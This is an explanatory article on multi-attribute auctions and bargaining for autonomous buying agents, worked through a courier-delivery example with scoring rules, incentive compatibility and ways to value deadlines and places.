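# Multi-attribute auctions: how autonomous agents can settle deadlines, places and other non-price terms by bidding

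## The problem and the ideas it rests on

In a multi-attribute auction, bidders compete on several features of a deal at once, usually the price and terms such as the delivery deadline, handover point or quality. In the most common form, a buyer announces a scoring formula and asks for offers, each supplier states a price and describes what it would deliver, and the buyer uses the formula to rank the offers. Governments and companies buy this way. Designers of software agents, programs that act for a person or a firm, adopted the idea because such agents often have to settle when and where something will happen as well as what it costs.

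Suppose a buyer's agent needs one parcel delivered. Delivery can be fast (for example, by 18:00 today) or slow (tomorrow), and the courier can leave the parcel at a depot or bring it to the door. Speed and place are the terms of this deal. A term, or attribute, is any feature of a deal other than price. A configuration is one complete choice of terms, such as "fast, at the door", and this deal has four possible configurations. Three couriers, X, Y and Z, could do the job. For each configuration, the table gives the buyer's value and each courier's cost in euros, with value minus cost in brackets.

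| | Slow, depot | Fast, depot | Slow, door | Fast, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value | 40 | 52 | 48 | 60 |
| Cost to X | 20 (20) | 26 (**26**) | 31 (17) | 37 (23) |
| Cost to Y | 17 (23) | 32 (20) | 20 (**28**) | 35 (25) |
| Cost to Z | 15 (**25**) | 30 (22) | 27 (21) | 42 (18) |

The figure in brackets is the surplus, which is the delivery's value to the buyer minus its cost. X does best with a fast delivery to the depot (26), Y with a slow one to the door (28) and Z with a slow one to the depot (25), so the best configuration depends on who wins. The buyer values speed at 12 euros and delivery to the door at 8. Speed adds 6 euros to X's costs and delivery to the door adds 11, so X should offer only speed. Y should offer only delivery to the door, because that adds 3 euros to its costs while speed adds 15. Neither extra is worth what it would cost Z. The buyer values fast delivery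 to the door most, but that configuration does not give the highest surplus for any of the three.

The agent knows only the top row of the table. If it could see the rest, it would hire Y for a slow delivery to the door and would not need an auction. Each courier's costs are its private information, which game theorists call its type, and a courier will overstate them if it expects to gain by doing so.

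### The second-price auction

Suppose the buyer's agent has settled on slow delivery to the door and only the price is open. The economist William Vickrey described a suitable auction in 1961. In the selling version, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so in the buying version the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If the three couriers bid their true costs (X 31, Y 20, Z 27), Y wins, receives 27 and makes a profit of 7.

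No courier can gain by lying about its cost. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* gives a short proof for auctions that sell an item, and the same argument works here. Let c be a courier's cost and m its rivals' lowest bid.

- If c is below m, every bid under m wins and earns the same profit, m − c. A bid above m loses the job and earns nothing.
- If c is above m, the true bid loses and earns nothing. Only a bid under m would win, and the courier would then receive m for a job that costs it more.
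- If c equals m, the profit is zero whether the courier wins or loses.

A courier therefore cannot do better than to bid c, whatever its rivals bid. Their bids set the price, and its own bid determines only whether it takes the job at that price.

Under the more familiar rule, the winner receives what it asked for. Y would earn nothing by winning with a bid of 20, so it should ask for a little less than its cheapest rival, and it has to guess what that rival will ask. If Y guesses badly and asks for 29 while Z asks for 28, the job goes to the wrong courier, Z. This changes more than how the money is divided, because the total surplus is 21 euros instead of 28.

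The proof depends on two conditions that a designer of software agents could easily break. One is that bidders care only about their own profit. Bonanno's open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) includes this condition in the theorem by calling the bidder "selfish and greedy". If Z wants to hurt Y, it can bid 21 instead of 27, and Y is then paid 6 euros less. This costs Z nothing as long as Y bids below 21.

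Bids must also stay hidden until everyone has bid. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and colleagues, 2022) shows what goes wrong when bidders move in turn and see the earlier bids. In a courier version of its example, Y bids first, in public, and the other two plan to bid 21 if Y bids exactly 20, and 40 otherwise. If Y honestly bids its cost of 20 euros, it receives 21 and earns 1. If it bids 19, it receives 40 and earns 20. The others' plan is odd, but a guarantee that holds "whatever the others do" has to cover it. Simultaneous sealed bids restore the guarantee, as does a price that moves continuously while bidders drop out.

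### What counts as a good outcome

When the terms are open again, the second-price rule can no longer rank offers by price alone. If X asks 26 for a fast delivery to the depot and Y asks 20 for a slow one to the door, the lower price need not be the better offer. The offers can be compared if preferences are quasilinear, which means that money is added to or subtracted from the value of the other terms. A buyer who values a slow delivery to the door at 48 and pays a price p gains 48 − p, and Y gains p − 20. Every term then has a money equivalent. This assumption can fail. For example, an agent with a hard limit of 30 euros cannot pay 35 for a delivery, however much its owner would gain from it.

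Designers accept the assumption because so few rules resist manipulation without it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nisan derives, covers choices made without payments. It shows that if at least three outcomes are possible and participants may rank them in any order, the only rule nobody can manipulate is one that lets a single participant dictate the outcome. With payments, other rules can also resist manipulation.

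With quasilinear preferences, the price changes how the buyer and supplier divide the total surplus but not its size. At a price of 27 the buyer gains 21 and Y gains 7; at 22 the buyer gains 26 and Y gains 2, so the total is 28 in both cases. An outcome is efficient if it pairs the supplier and configuration with the largest total surplus. Of the twelve pairings in the table, that is Y with slow delivery to the door. Because efficiency depends only on the total, a buyer may well prefer a less efficient auction that gives it a bigger share.

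A set of rules that turns reports into an outcome and payments is a mechanism. It is incentive compatible if each agent's best strategy is to report its type truthfully. The strong form, known as dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires this whatever the other agents report. For a courier, write t for its payment and c(a) for its true cost of the job a that it gets when it reports truthfully, and t′ and c(a′) for the same things after some false report. A losing courier has no job and no cost. The condition is

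t − c(a) ≥ t′ − c(a′)

for every false report and every combination of reports by the others. A weaker form asks only that truth be best on average, given an agent's beliefs about the others and supposing that they report truthfully as well.

Nisan proves a test for judging a proposed design. A mechanism is incentive compatible in the strong form exactly when it meets two conditions for every agent. The agent's payment for a given outcome depends only on the others' reports, and the mechanism picks the outcome the agent likes best at those prices, among those the agent could bring about by changing its own report. The rule that pays winners what they ask fails the first condition, because Y can change its payment for the same job by changing its bid.

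In principle, a designer loses nothing by considering only truthful mechanisms. A truthful mechanism can achieve whatever any other set of rules achieves in dominant strategies, by taking the agents' reports and playing their strategies for them. Economists call this the revelation principle. The principle does not account for how much the agents have to communicate, and Nisan notes that auctions with several rounds can reduce this communication considerably.

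Two more conditions concern money. A mechanism is individually rational if no participant ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. In the second-price example, Y receives 27, which is more than its cost of 20, and the losers neither pay nor receive anything. The buyer also gains, since it pays 27 for something it values at 48. If the second-lowest bid had been 55, the buyer would have overpaid by 7 euros, so a buyer needs the right to set a maximum price. A mechanism is budget balanced if it needs no outside money and has none left over. The example meets this condition because Y receives exactly what the buyer pays. If a platform charged the buyer 28 and passed on 27, the mechanism would be only weakly balanced, with 1 euro left over.

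### Three situations that need different rules

How many of these properties a designer can achieve at once depends on who holds private information and who is affected by the result.

In the simplest case, a single buyer's agent publishes its values of 40, 52, 48 and 60, or some other formula for ranking offers, and commits to it. The rules then only have to get the couriers to reveal their costs. Each courier can work out which configuration creates the most surplus under the published numbers, so the couriers compete on that surplus alone (26, 28 and 25), much as they would in an ordinary auction. Because the mechanism takes the published numbers as given, it guarantees truthful bidding only by the couriers. The buyer may still have reasons to publish something other than its real values.

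The problem is harder when both sides have private preferences. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulate such markets, where the customers' agents do not know at first which businesses can meet a request or at what price, and the businesses' agents do not know the customers' budgets or tastes. The buyer must then also report its values to the mechanism, and it can lie. Nisan analyses the simplest case, with one buyer and one seller. Suppose Y is the only courier and has a secret cost of 20 euros, while the buyer has a secret value of 48 euros. For honesty to be the best strategy for both, the buyer's payment must not depend on the buyer's report, and the amount Y receives must not depend on Y's report. The standard solution has the buyer pay Y's cost of 20 and Y receive the buyer's value of 48. Both report honestly and the delivery takes place, but someone else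 must cover the difference of 28 euros. Nisan proves that any efficient mechanism for such a trade must subsidise it if truthful reporting is to be a dominant strategy and neither side is to lose by taking part.

In the remaining situation, several agents must share one time or place. For example, a van might stop once for a whole street, at one corner and one hour, though each household would like the stop nearer home. If the agents merely state how much they care about each option and the option with the largest total is chosen, every agent has reason to exaggerate.

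The classic remedy is the pivotal mechanism, which Edward Clarke published in 1971 and which makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. An agent pays only if its report changes the decision, and it pays what the change costs everyone else. Suppose three neighbours are considering a shared parcel locker that costs 30 euros and is worth 20, 8 and 7 euros to them. The total of 35 euros justifies the locker, but no two of the values add up to 30. Each neighbour therefore pays 30 euros minus the value to the other two, or 15, 3 and 2 euros. No neighbour can gain by lying, but the payments total 20 euros, 10 less than the locker costs. Nisan shows that such a shortfall is also unavoidable if the decision is to be efficient and nobody is to end up worse off.

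### Where the question comes from, and why it is back

The theory began in procurement economics. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, modelled government purchases in which firms bid on both price and quality, and the buyer designs a scoring rule to rank the bids. Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, described the procedure as one that buyers commonly use for differentiated products, and extended the analysis to suppliers whose private information has several dimensions, like the couriers' costs above. Researchers on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs interacting with one another, had already adopted the model. David, Azoulay-Schwartz and Kraus (2003), in *Bidders’ Strategy for Multi-Attribute Sequential English Auctions with a Deadline*, built on Che's assumptions for a market with one buyer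 agent and several seller agents. Their examples of terms include the starting time and deadline of a task and the arrival time of a cargo. The same community had also long studied bargaining. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces that research from the formal agent theories of 1995, through rules for conceding as a deadline approaches and competitions between negotiating programs, to today's language models.

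For years the practical obstacle was effort, since few people would type in four values for every parcel they order and few couriers would price every configuration by hand. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents change this by making it much easier to find out what people want, enforce commitments and verify identities, so that mechanisms once attractive only in theory become feasible at scale. Agents already trade for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), they closed 186 deals for 69 employees with no preset negotiation protocol. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid in multi-attribute auctions, defining surplus as in the courier table.

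The technical standards for trade between autonomous agents do not yet settle who gets a resource when many agents want it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists what each new protocol does: one lets an agent reach a resource, another lets it pay, and a third covers its identity and past behaviour. The list marks the question of who gets the resource as "Not yet answered".

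Even with cheap agents, buyers can end up with terms they don't want. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people cannot fully spell out what they want and that agents misread what people do say, especially when many features matter at once. Incentive compatibility doesn't prevent this, because it only gives an agent a reason to report its understanding of the owner's wishes truthfully. Suppose the buyer's agent values delivery to the door at 2 euros when its owner values it at 8. Every courier bids honestly and the auction works as designed, but X wins with a fast delivery to the depot. Delivery to the door, which the owner wanted, would have produced 2 euros more surplus.

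## Choosing between an auction, a fixed specification and bargaining

Instead of auctioning the terms, the buyer's agent in the courier example could set them itself and let the couriers compete on price alone, or it could bargain with the couriers over everything. Both are easier to set up than an auction over terms, since neither needs a published formula for comparing unlike offers.

### What it costs to fix the terms

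The first four rows of the table show the results when the agent fixes a configuration and runs a second-price auction on price. In the last row, the agent leaves the terms open and publishes its true values. Y then wins and leaves the buyer 26 euros of surplus, the amount that the runner-up, X, could have offered.

| Terms | Winner | Price | Total surplus | Buyer keeps | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
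| Slow, depot | Z | 17 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Fast, depot | X | 30 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Slow, door | Y | 27 | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Fast, door | Y | 37 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Open | Y (slow, door) | 22 | 28 | 26 | 2 |

A bad choice of terms wastes up to 3 euros of surplus. In the third row, the agent has guessed the efficient configuration, yet the buyer keeps less than in any other row. Slow delivery to the door suits only Y, so X and Z compete weakly for it and Y keeps the difference. With open terms, X can offer fast delivery to the depot, the job it does best, and Y has to give up 5 euros to beat it.

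Asker and Cantillon prove in their 2008 paper that a buyer always does better on average by leaving the terms open than by setting minimum standards and having suppliers compete on price. Under minimum standards, suppliers deliver exactly the minimum, because anything more costs them money. In a second-price auction, the buyer then keeps the second-largest of the suppliers' surpluses at that minimum. With open terms, it keeps the second-largest of their best surpluses, and no supplier's best surplus can be smaller than its surplus at the minimum. The result also holds for the other standard auction formats when suppliers' costs are drawn independently from the same distribution, because the buyer's average gain is then the same in each format.

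The proof applies when the buyer scores offers by its true values. Suppose the agent wrongly publishes 30 euros for each extra instead of 12 for speed and 8 for the door. Every courier then does best to offer both, so Y wins at 37 and the buyer keeps 23. The result is the same as if the agent had fixed a fast delivery to the door. Fixing the terms is reasonable when only one configuration is useful to the buyer, or when the owner cannot say roughly what an extra is worth.

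### Auctions with an unannounced rule

A buyer may want offers on all terms without telling suppliers how it will rank them. In a menu auction, each supplier submits a list of configurations with a price for each, and the buyer picks the one it likes best. In a "beauty contest", each supplier submits a single offer, knowing that terms matter but not how much. Asker and Cantillon compared both with a scoring auction that uses the buyer's true values, and the result depends on the format.

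| Alternative | Ascending | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Scoring strictly better | Scoring strictly better | Scoring strictly better |
| Menu auction | Equal | Equal | Depends on the buyer |
| Beauty contest | Equal | Scoring strictly better | No theorem |

In the second-price format, a courier can do no better than list every configuration at cost, for much the same reason as in an ordinary second-price auction. The agent picks Y's slow delivery to the door at 20, finds that the best losing entry would have left it 26, and raises Y's price to 22, which is the same result as in the scoring auction. In a beauty contest, a courier should also bid its cost, but it has to guess which configuration to offer. If Y guesses that the buyer is in a hurry and offers fast delivery to the door at 35, while X and Z offer their best configurations, X wins. Total surplus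 falls to 26, and the buyer keeps 25. The ranking is strict because some guesses will be wrong.

In an ascending auction a wrong guess does little harm, because the supplier can try again. A losing supplier offers every other configuration that would earn it the same profit before it accepts a smaller profit, so it eventually offers the buyer's favourite. As the bidding steps shrink, all three procedures give the buyer the same gain, but they take different amounts of effort. With ten yes-or-no terms, a bidder might have to try 1,024 configurations at each profit level. Asker and Cantillon treat the effort of bidding as a reason to prefer the scoring auction even where their theorem shows a tie.

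Asker and Cantillon show that every equilibrium of the first-price menu auction is inefficient when the buyer's taste can vary continuously. The winner is paid the price it bid, and suppliers would like to earn different profits from buyers with different tastes, but they do not know which buyer they face. If the basic offer on the menu is too attractive, a buyer who cares a lot about quality will take it. Suppliers therefore make the basic offer worse than is efficient and trim the price of the better one.

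An inefficient auction can still suit some buyers. In a simpler version with two kinds of buyer, the one who values quality more does at least as well with the menu auction, because of the reduced price, and the other does at least as well with the scoring auction. This advantage may disappear if buyers know their tastes before they choose a procedure. Suppliers could then infer that anyone running a menu auction cares about quality, and the two procedures would give the same result.

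Secrecy also makes the second-price format hard to trust. If the agent claims that X's offer was worth 27.50 to it rather than 26, it pays Y 20.50 instead of 22, and Y cannot check the claim. Couriers who expect this have no reason to list their true costs. If the agent publishes its formula and opens the losing offers to inspection, anyone can recalculate the payment.

### The case for bargaining

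Everything so far assumes that several suppliers want the job and that the buyer can describe it. Buyers often avoid auctions when these conditions fail. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examines private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. It suggests that auctions may perform poorly when projects are complex, the contract leaves parts of the design open and few bidders are available. The data show which procedure buyers chose, so they are a weaker guide to how much buyers would have lost by choosing the other one.

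Herweg and Schmidt (2017) argue in *Auctions vs. Negotiations* that a price-only auction discourages suppliers from sharing information early, which leads to costly renegotiation. Suppose only Y knows that roadworks will block the buyer's street tomorrow and that the parcel should go to the back gate. If Y mentions this before the auction, the agent corrects the order and all three couriers bid on the corrected version. If Y keeps quiet, it can win the faulty order and charge for the change later, when the buyer has nobody else to turn to.

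In their model, however, a scoring auction is efficient if the buyer can set out in advance the main features of any improvement a supplier might propose. Here the agent would have to list "back gate" as a possible handover point and give it a value, so that Y would earn something by proposing it. The case for bargaining is strongest when the buyer cannot write such a list because it does not know what might be wrong with its plan.

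Having few suppliers is a weaker reason to bargain. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) shows that hard bargaining does little to make up for weak competition. Its example concerns a seller, but it can be adapted to a buyer. Suppose a delivery is worth 40 euros to the buyer, and a courier's secret cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 euros. A buyer with one courier and all the bargaining power does best with a final offer of 20 euros. The courier accepts half the time, so the buyer gains 10 euros on average. With two such couriers in a plain second-price auction, the buyer pays the higher of the two costs, which averages 26.67 euros, and gains 13.33 euros on average.

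The proof borrows the idea of marginal revenue from the theory of monopoly. If the buyer raises its offer just enough to attract a courier with cost c, it gains 40 − c from that courier but pays more to every cheaper one it might have met. The net effect is 40 − 2c. The buyer's average gain equals the average of this figure for whoever gets the job, or zero when nobody does. So a perfect bargainer with one courier earns the average of

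max(40 − 2c, 0),

while the auction with two couriers, whose costs are c and d, earns the average of

max(40 − 2c, 40 − 2d).

The second courier's figure also averages zero, but it varies. Sometimes it is well above zero, and when it is below, the buyer can still use the first courier, so the auction does better on average. Bulow and Klemperer extend the argument to any number of bidders. They show that an auction with one extra bidder beats every possible negotiation without that bidder, provided that bidders are risk-neutral, their private information is independent and the other side can expect the same of each of them.

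Defenders of bargaining can fairly object that the extra bidder must be serious. In the example, the second courier must be able to do the job for 40 euros or less. If there is more than a one-in-four chance that it can't, the buyer is better off making one courier a well-chosen final offer. A long list of registered suppliers doesn't show that there are enough serious bidders if most of them do not serve the buyer's town.

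Preparing a bid may also cost money. For the selling case, Bulow and Klemperer (2009), in *Why Do Sellers (Usually) Prefer Auctions?*, compare a simultaneous auction with a sequential process in which potential buyers decide in turn whether to enter the bidding. The sequential process is always more efficient, because fewer buyers spend money on bids that have no chance. But an early bidder can scare off later ones with a high bid, and the seller usually earns less than in an auction. The procedure that is best for the party running it can therefore differ from the one that is best for the market as a whole.

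Estimates from real tenders are consistent with the theory, though the size of the effect varies. The OECD cites a 2006 study of Japanese aid projects, in which a 1% increase in the number of bidders was associated with bids about 0.2% lower. It also cites a 2002 study of French water concessions, in which costs fell by about 10% when competitive tendering became mandatory.

### Bargaining when quality is open too

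Bulow and Klemperer's 1996 theorem covers deals in which only the price is left to settle, and it compares bargaining with an auction that has one extra bidder. Asker and Cantillon's *Procurement when price and quality matter* (2010) makes a comparison closer to the courier problem, with the same two suppliers in both procedures. Each supplier has a secret fixed cost and a secret cost of raising quality. In the bargaining procedure, the buyer deals with one supplier at a time and cannot return to a supplier after talks with it fail.

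The results are on a scale where 0 is what the buyer gets from an efficient auction and 100 is what it would get from the best possible mechanism. With all cost combinations equally likely, the best scoring auction averaged 82.5. The best possible bargaining averaged about −153, so the buyer would have done better with the efficient auction. Bargaining's average was above zero in only one of 19 settings, so it is hard to dispute that it generally did worse than the efficient auction. The losses look more dramatic than they are because the scale measures shares of the gap between two good procedures, not shares of the deal's value.

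One-at-a-time bargaining often gives the job to the wrong supplier. If the agent meets X first and offers 28 euros for a fast delivery to the depot, X accepts and the agent never finds out about Y. If it offers 25, X refuses and the agent can't go back to it, although Y might be worse. Bargaining did well when the suppliers' fixed costs hardly differed. The buyer can then sort suppliers by the quality it asks for and has less need to make them compete.

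Asker and Cantillon also let the buyer return to one supplier after both had refused. In the equilibrium most favourable to the buyer, this raised the buyer's gain at every cost level they tried. On average, the buyer still did worse than with the best scoring auction. There were often other equilibria in which much of the benefit disappeared, because the buyer could not commit to how it would choose between the two suppliers.

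Asker and Cantillon suggest that professional buyers may keep bargaining because they like being in control, or because the model in their paper leaves out things that matter, such as terms no contract can cover and later renegotiation. A third possibility is that what people call negotiation often includes playing suppliers off against each other, which is close to an auction. That seems right, and it makes the dispute somewhat less sharp. For example, a buyer's agent that negotiates with three suppliers at once and asks each to beat the best offer so far is running an ascending auction with loose rules.

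One argument for bargaining applies even when there are many suppliers and the terms are clear. In *Procurement under public scrutiny*, Gretschko and Wambach (2016) consider a buyer who delegates the purchase to an agent who knows the buyer's preferences and may collude with a seller. In their model, a negotiation behind closed doors always produces more total surplus than a transparent auction. This goes against the usual belief that openness prevents collusion, so a designer should not assume that publishing everything protects the owner.

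European law favours auctions but allows negotiation. According to Dimitri's summary of the directives in *Auctions vs Negotiations* (2025), public bodies should use competitive tendering when they can describe the project precisely, and negotiate when there is only one supplier, in an emergency, or when the project is too complex to describe. Van Garsse (2026), in *(Choice of) award procedures*, writes that the 2014 directive widened the use of negotiation combined with competition, but that negotiating without first publishing a notice remains highly exceptional.

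### Two agents and no competitors

Sometimes there is only one supplier. Suppose the buyer's agent and Y have provisionally agreed on a fast delivery to the depot for 40 euros, from which the buyer gains 12 euros and Y gains 8. They then negotiate the other terms one at a time, keeping the price fixed. Y refuses to deliver to the door because that would cost it 3 euros more with no increase in price. The buyer refuses a slower delivery because that would leave it 12 euros worse off. Both refusals are sensible, so the deal doesn't change.

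If either side may propose a package, Y can offer to come to the door, but tomorrow instead of today, and charge 8 euros less. The buyer loses 12 euros on speed, gains 8 on place and saves 8 on price, so it is 4 euros better off. Y saves 15 on speed, spends 3 on place and gives up 8 on price, so it also gains 4. Each side gives way on the term that matters less to it than to the other, and the price cut splits the total gain equally.

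In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011) worked out how far this advantage extends when two agents take turns to make offers. In their model, the agents divide the value of each issue, which shrinks after every round, and neither gets anything if they reach the deadline without agreeing. An agent reasons backwards from the deadline to calculate what the other could get by waiting for the next round, and offers just that much now.

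In one example, two agents divide three pies over two rounds, and every pie shrinks by half after the first round. The whole pies are worth 1, 2 and 3 to agent A, which makes the first offer, and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to agent B. If B refused that offer, it could claim everything in the last round, worth half of 1.75, or 0.875. A therefore has to offer B shares worth 0.875 to B in the first round, and the procedure determines how much of its own value A gives up to do so.

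- If they settle each pie separately, A gives B half of each. A keeps 3.
- If they bundle the first two and settle the third separately, A can pay for its share of the second with a larger piece of the first. A keeps 3.75.
- If they bundle all three, A gives B seven eighths of the first pie, which B values as much as A does, and keeps the rest. A keeps 5.125.

B ends up with 0.875 each time. Fatima and colleagues prove that the package is the best procedure for both agents, but only in the sense that neither loses by using it. In this example, the agent that makes the first offer takes the whole improvement. The first mover also has an advantage in a symmetrical case with two pies, where it gets 2.25 and the other agent gets 1.5, whichever of them starts. A designer who wants a fair split has to consider how to choose who starts, for instance by drawing lots.

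In the analysis by Fatima and colleagues, the package remains best when the agents are unsure of each other's preferences, although agreement may then take several rounds. It also avoids the delay of taking issues in sequence. The exact result depends on preferences that add up in a simple way across issues. With more complicated preferences, finding the best trade can be so hard that agents have to approximate, and the package may then miss some gains. Fatima and colleagues also cite a 1996 model by Bac and Raff that has no deadlines and in which one side does not know how impatient the other is. In that model, settling issues one after another is sometimes better.

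### A test for the designer

The choice depends first on how many suppliers could do the job at a price the buyer would pay. If there is only one, the buyer's and supplier's agents should bargain over complete packages, including price. If there are two or more, an auction should be the default, and looking for another serious bidder will probably help the buyer more than spending the same time on bargaining tactics. The case for an auction is weaker if bids are expensive to prepare.

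The agent's next step is to try to list the possible configurations with a value for each. If it can do this for the parcel, it has what it needs for a scoring auction. If it does not know what suppliers might propose, it should talk to several of them first and hold the auction once the list is complete. If it is unsure only about the values, it can set the terms it has trouble valuing in advance and leave the others open to bidding.

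Somebody must be able to check every term that earns points. If nobody records when the parcel arrived, all three couriers will promise 18:00, since nobody can show that they were late. Leaving a term that can't be checked, such as careful handling, out of the score is safer, but a courier rewarded for speed alone may still throw the parcel over the gate. Where such terms matter most, a supplier with a reputation to lose may be a better choice than one with a good score.

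Finally, the buyer must be able to stick to its rules. The law usually binds public buyers to the criteria they announce. A private buyer can sign a contract with the bidders beforehand and let an outsider audit the result, or rely on its interest in keeping a good reputation. If none of this is possible, an ascending menu auction requires the least commitment. The buyer picks the offer it prefers in each round, and Asker and Cantillon note in their 2008 paper that choosing honestly is then in its own interest.

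## Putting deadlines and places on one scale with price

The usual scoring rule is the buyer's gain, which is the value of a configuration minus its price. In the courier example, the agent values a slow delivery to the depot at 40 euros and adds 12 for speed and 8 for delivery to the door. Some buyers deliberately publish different values to pay less, but they still have to know their true values first.

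### Deadlines

The 12 euros for speed is the difference in value between only two delivery times, 18:00 today and some time tomorrow. Suppose "tomorrow" means 10:00, 16 hours later, and couriers may promise any time in between. The table shows what a delivery to the depot is worth under three rules. The per-hour rule takes off 0.75 euros for each hour after 18:00. The step rule takes off 12 euros once 18:00 has passed. The mixed rule takes off 4 euros once 18:00 has passed and another 0.50 euros for each hour after 18:00.

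| Promised time | Per hour | Step | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 19:00 | 51.25 | 40 | 47.50 |
| 22:00 | 49 | 40 | 46 |
| 10:00 tomorrow | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The rules give the same values for the earliest and latest delivery times, so asking what "fast" is worth compared with "slow" won't tell the agent which rule to use. It has to find out why the owner is in a hurry. If the parcel contains a part for an idle machine, every hour of delay costs money. If it contains a present for a party at 18:00, all later times are equally bad. An owner who would have to cancel an evening out and then go on waiting needs the mixed rule.

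The choice of rule affects what couriers offer. Suppose X has a van that passes the depot at 22:00 anyway and could deliver then for 22 euros, 4 euros less than by 18:00. Under the per-hour rule, the later delivery creates a surplus of 27 euros, compared with 26 for delivery by 18:00, so X offers it. Under the mixed rule the later delivery creates only 24 euros, and under the step rule 18, so X keeps to 18:00. The step rule also makes a single minute worth 12 euros and gives a courier no reason to arrive earlier than 17:59.

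Early delivery can also be a problem. Hubl, Mueller and Merkert (2015), in *Coordination of Just-in-Time Deliveries with Multi-attribute Auctions*, designed scores for trucks that bring asphalt to a paving machine. If a truck is late, the machine stops and leaves irregularities in the road. If trucks arrive too soon, they queue at the site and are unavailable elsewhere. The paper's linear rule gives the most points for the desired time and reduces them evenly to zero at the earliest and latest acceptable times. If the desired time is 18:00, the limits are 16:00 and 22:00, and the maximum is 12 points, deliveries at 17:00 and 20:00 both earn 6 points. These uneven limits make an hour too early as bad as two hours too late. The paper also gives a quadratic rule, in which the penalty for one more minute changes with the size of the deviation.

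### Places

An agent can often value a place by what the trip there costs the owner. Suppose the owner needs 20 minutes to go to the depot and back, values that time at 18 euros an hour and pays 2 euros for the bus. The trip costs 8 euros, which is why delivery to the door is worth 8 euros more. The same formula covers places the owner has never thought about. A five-minute round trip on foot to a parcel locker costs 1.50 euros, so a slow delivery to the locker is worth 48 − 1.50 = 46.50 euros.

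Hubl and colleagues treat place in a similar way. The buyer names a reference point, and suppliers bid a distance from it, which the buyer may measure by road, in travel time or in fuel. If the place is not negotiable, the only acceptable distance is zero. They point out that any such measure loses information, because it reduces a position on a map to one number.

A formula based on distance can overstate how inconvenient a place is. A railway station may be as far from the owner's home as the depot is, so the formula adds 8 euros for it, even if the owner changes trains there every evening and makes no extra trip. When there are only a few possible sites, it is safer to list them and give each its own value. A formula makes more sense when couriers can propose any address in town.

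### Terms that interact

The station is convenient only if the parcel is there when the owner passes through. Suppose the owner will be there at 18:15 today but not tomorrow. In the next table, the station replaces the door, and only courier X serves it. Speed is now worth 12 euros at the depot and 20 at the station.

| | Slow, depot | Fast, depot | Slow, station | Fast, station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
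| True value | 40 | 52 | 40 | 60 |
| Sum of separate answers | 40 | 52 | 40 | 52 |
| Closest additive score | 38 | 54 | 42 | 58 |
| Cost to X | 20 | 26 | 27 | 33 |

An additive score gives each term its own number and adds the numbers up. If the agent asks about one term at a time, starting from a slow delivery to the depot, it learns that speed is worth 12 euros and the station nothing. It therefore values a fast delivery to the station at 52 euros, which is 8 euros below the true value. The third row shows the additive score that comes closest to the true values overall, but it is still off by 2 euros for every combination of speed and place. With either score, X offers a fast delivery to the depot, which creates a surplus of 26 euros. It would offer a fast delivery to the station if the score matched the true values, and the surplus would be 27 euros.

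Additive scores are exact only if the amount the buyer would pay to change one term never depends on the other terms. The original courier table meets this condition, since speed adds 12 euros both at the depot and at the door. Engel and Wellman (2014), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, say that the condition rarely holds in practice. Their main example is a company buying hard drives, which values a long warranty more if the brand is unreliable. They also point out a problem with asking about terms separately. If the value of speed depends on the place, an owner asked only about speed has no correct answer.

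Multiplying the points for each term is one way to let terms interact, but it is crude. As Hubl and colleagues note, a single bad term then pulls the whole score towards zero, however good the rest are. When the points are added instead, a good term can make up for a bad one. If a delivery after midnight would be useless, the buyer can refuse such offers and still score the others by addition.

Only the buyer's side needs this care. A courier's costs can depend on the terms in any way, because the courier works out its own best offer.

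### Scoring overlapping groups

The agent could avoid the problem by valuing every configuration separately, but the number of configurations grows exponentially with the number of terms. Five terms with six levels each, such as six delivery times and six places, give 6⁵ = 7,776 configurations to value, while an additive score needs only 5 × 6 = 30 numbers.

Generalized additive independence is a compromise between the two. The agent puts terms that affect each other into groups, values each combination within a group and adds up the groups. A term may belong to more than one group. Suppose the owner can also have the parcel stored for a week, which is worth 5 euros at the depot and 2 at the station, however fast the delivery is. Speed and storage both depend on the place but not on each other, so the value splits into two parts:

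u(speed, place, storage) = f(speed, place) + g(place, storage).

Here f is the row of true values in the table (40, 52, 40 and 60). The function g is zero without storage, 5 with storage at the depot and 2 with storage at the station. A fast delivery to the station with storage is worth 60 + 2 = 62 euros.

Engel and Wellman show how to find such a split with simple questions about money. The agent picks two terms, holds the rest fixed and asks how much a change in one of them is worth. It then changes the other term and asks again. If the answer stays the same for all levels of the two terms and of the fixed terms, the two don't need to share a group. The agent links every pair that fails this test. Each group is then a set of terms that are all linked to one another, with no other term linked to all of them.

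When groups overlap, the agent has to avoid counting the shared term twice. It chooses a reference configuration, here a slow delivery to the depot without storage. To value a fast delivery to the station with storage, it starts with the value of the same delivery without storage (60), adds the value of a slow delivery to the station with storage (42) and subtracts the value of a slow delivery to the station without storage (40). The result is again 62.

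In the example with five terms, two overlapping pairs would need 36 numbers each and the two remaining terms 6 each, for a total of 84. The saving is larger in Engel and Wellman's hard-drive example, which has ten terms, including delivery time, insurance and payment date, and 437,400 possible configurations. Late delivery makes insurance more valuable and late payment makes insurance less necessary, so these three terms form a group. With Engel and Wellman's groups, the buyer needs fewer than 200 numbers, compared with 38 for a purely additive score.

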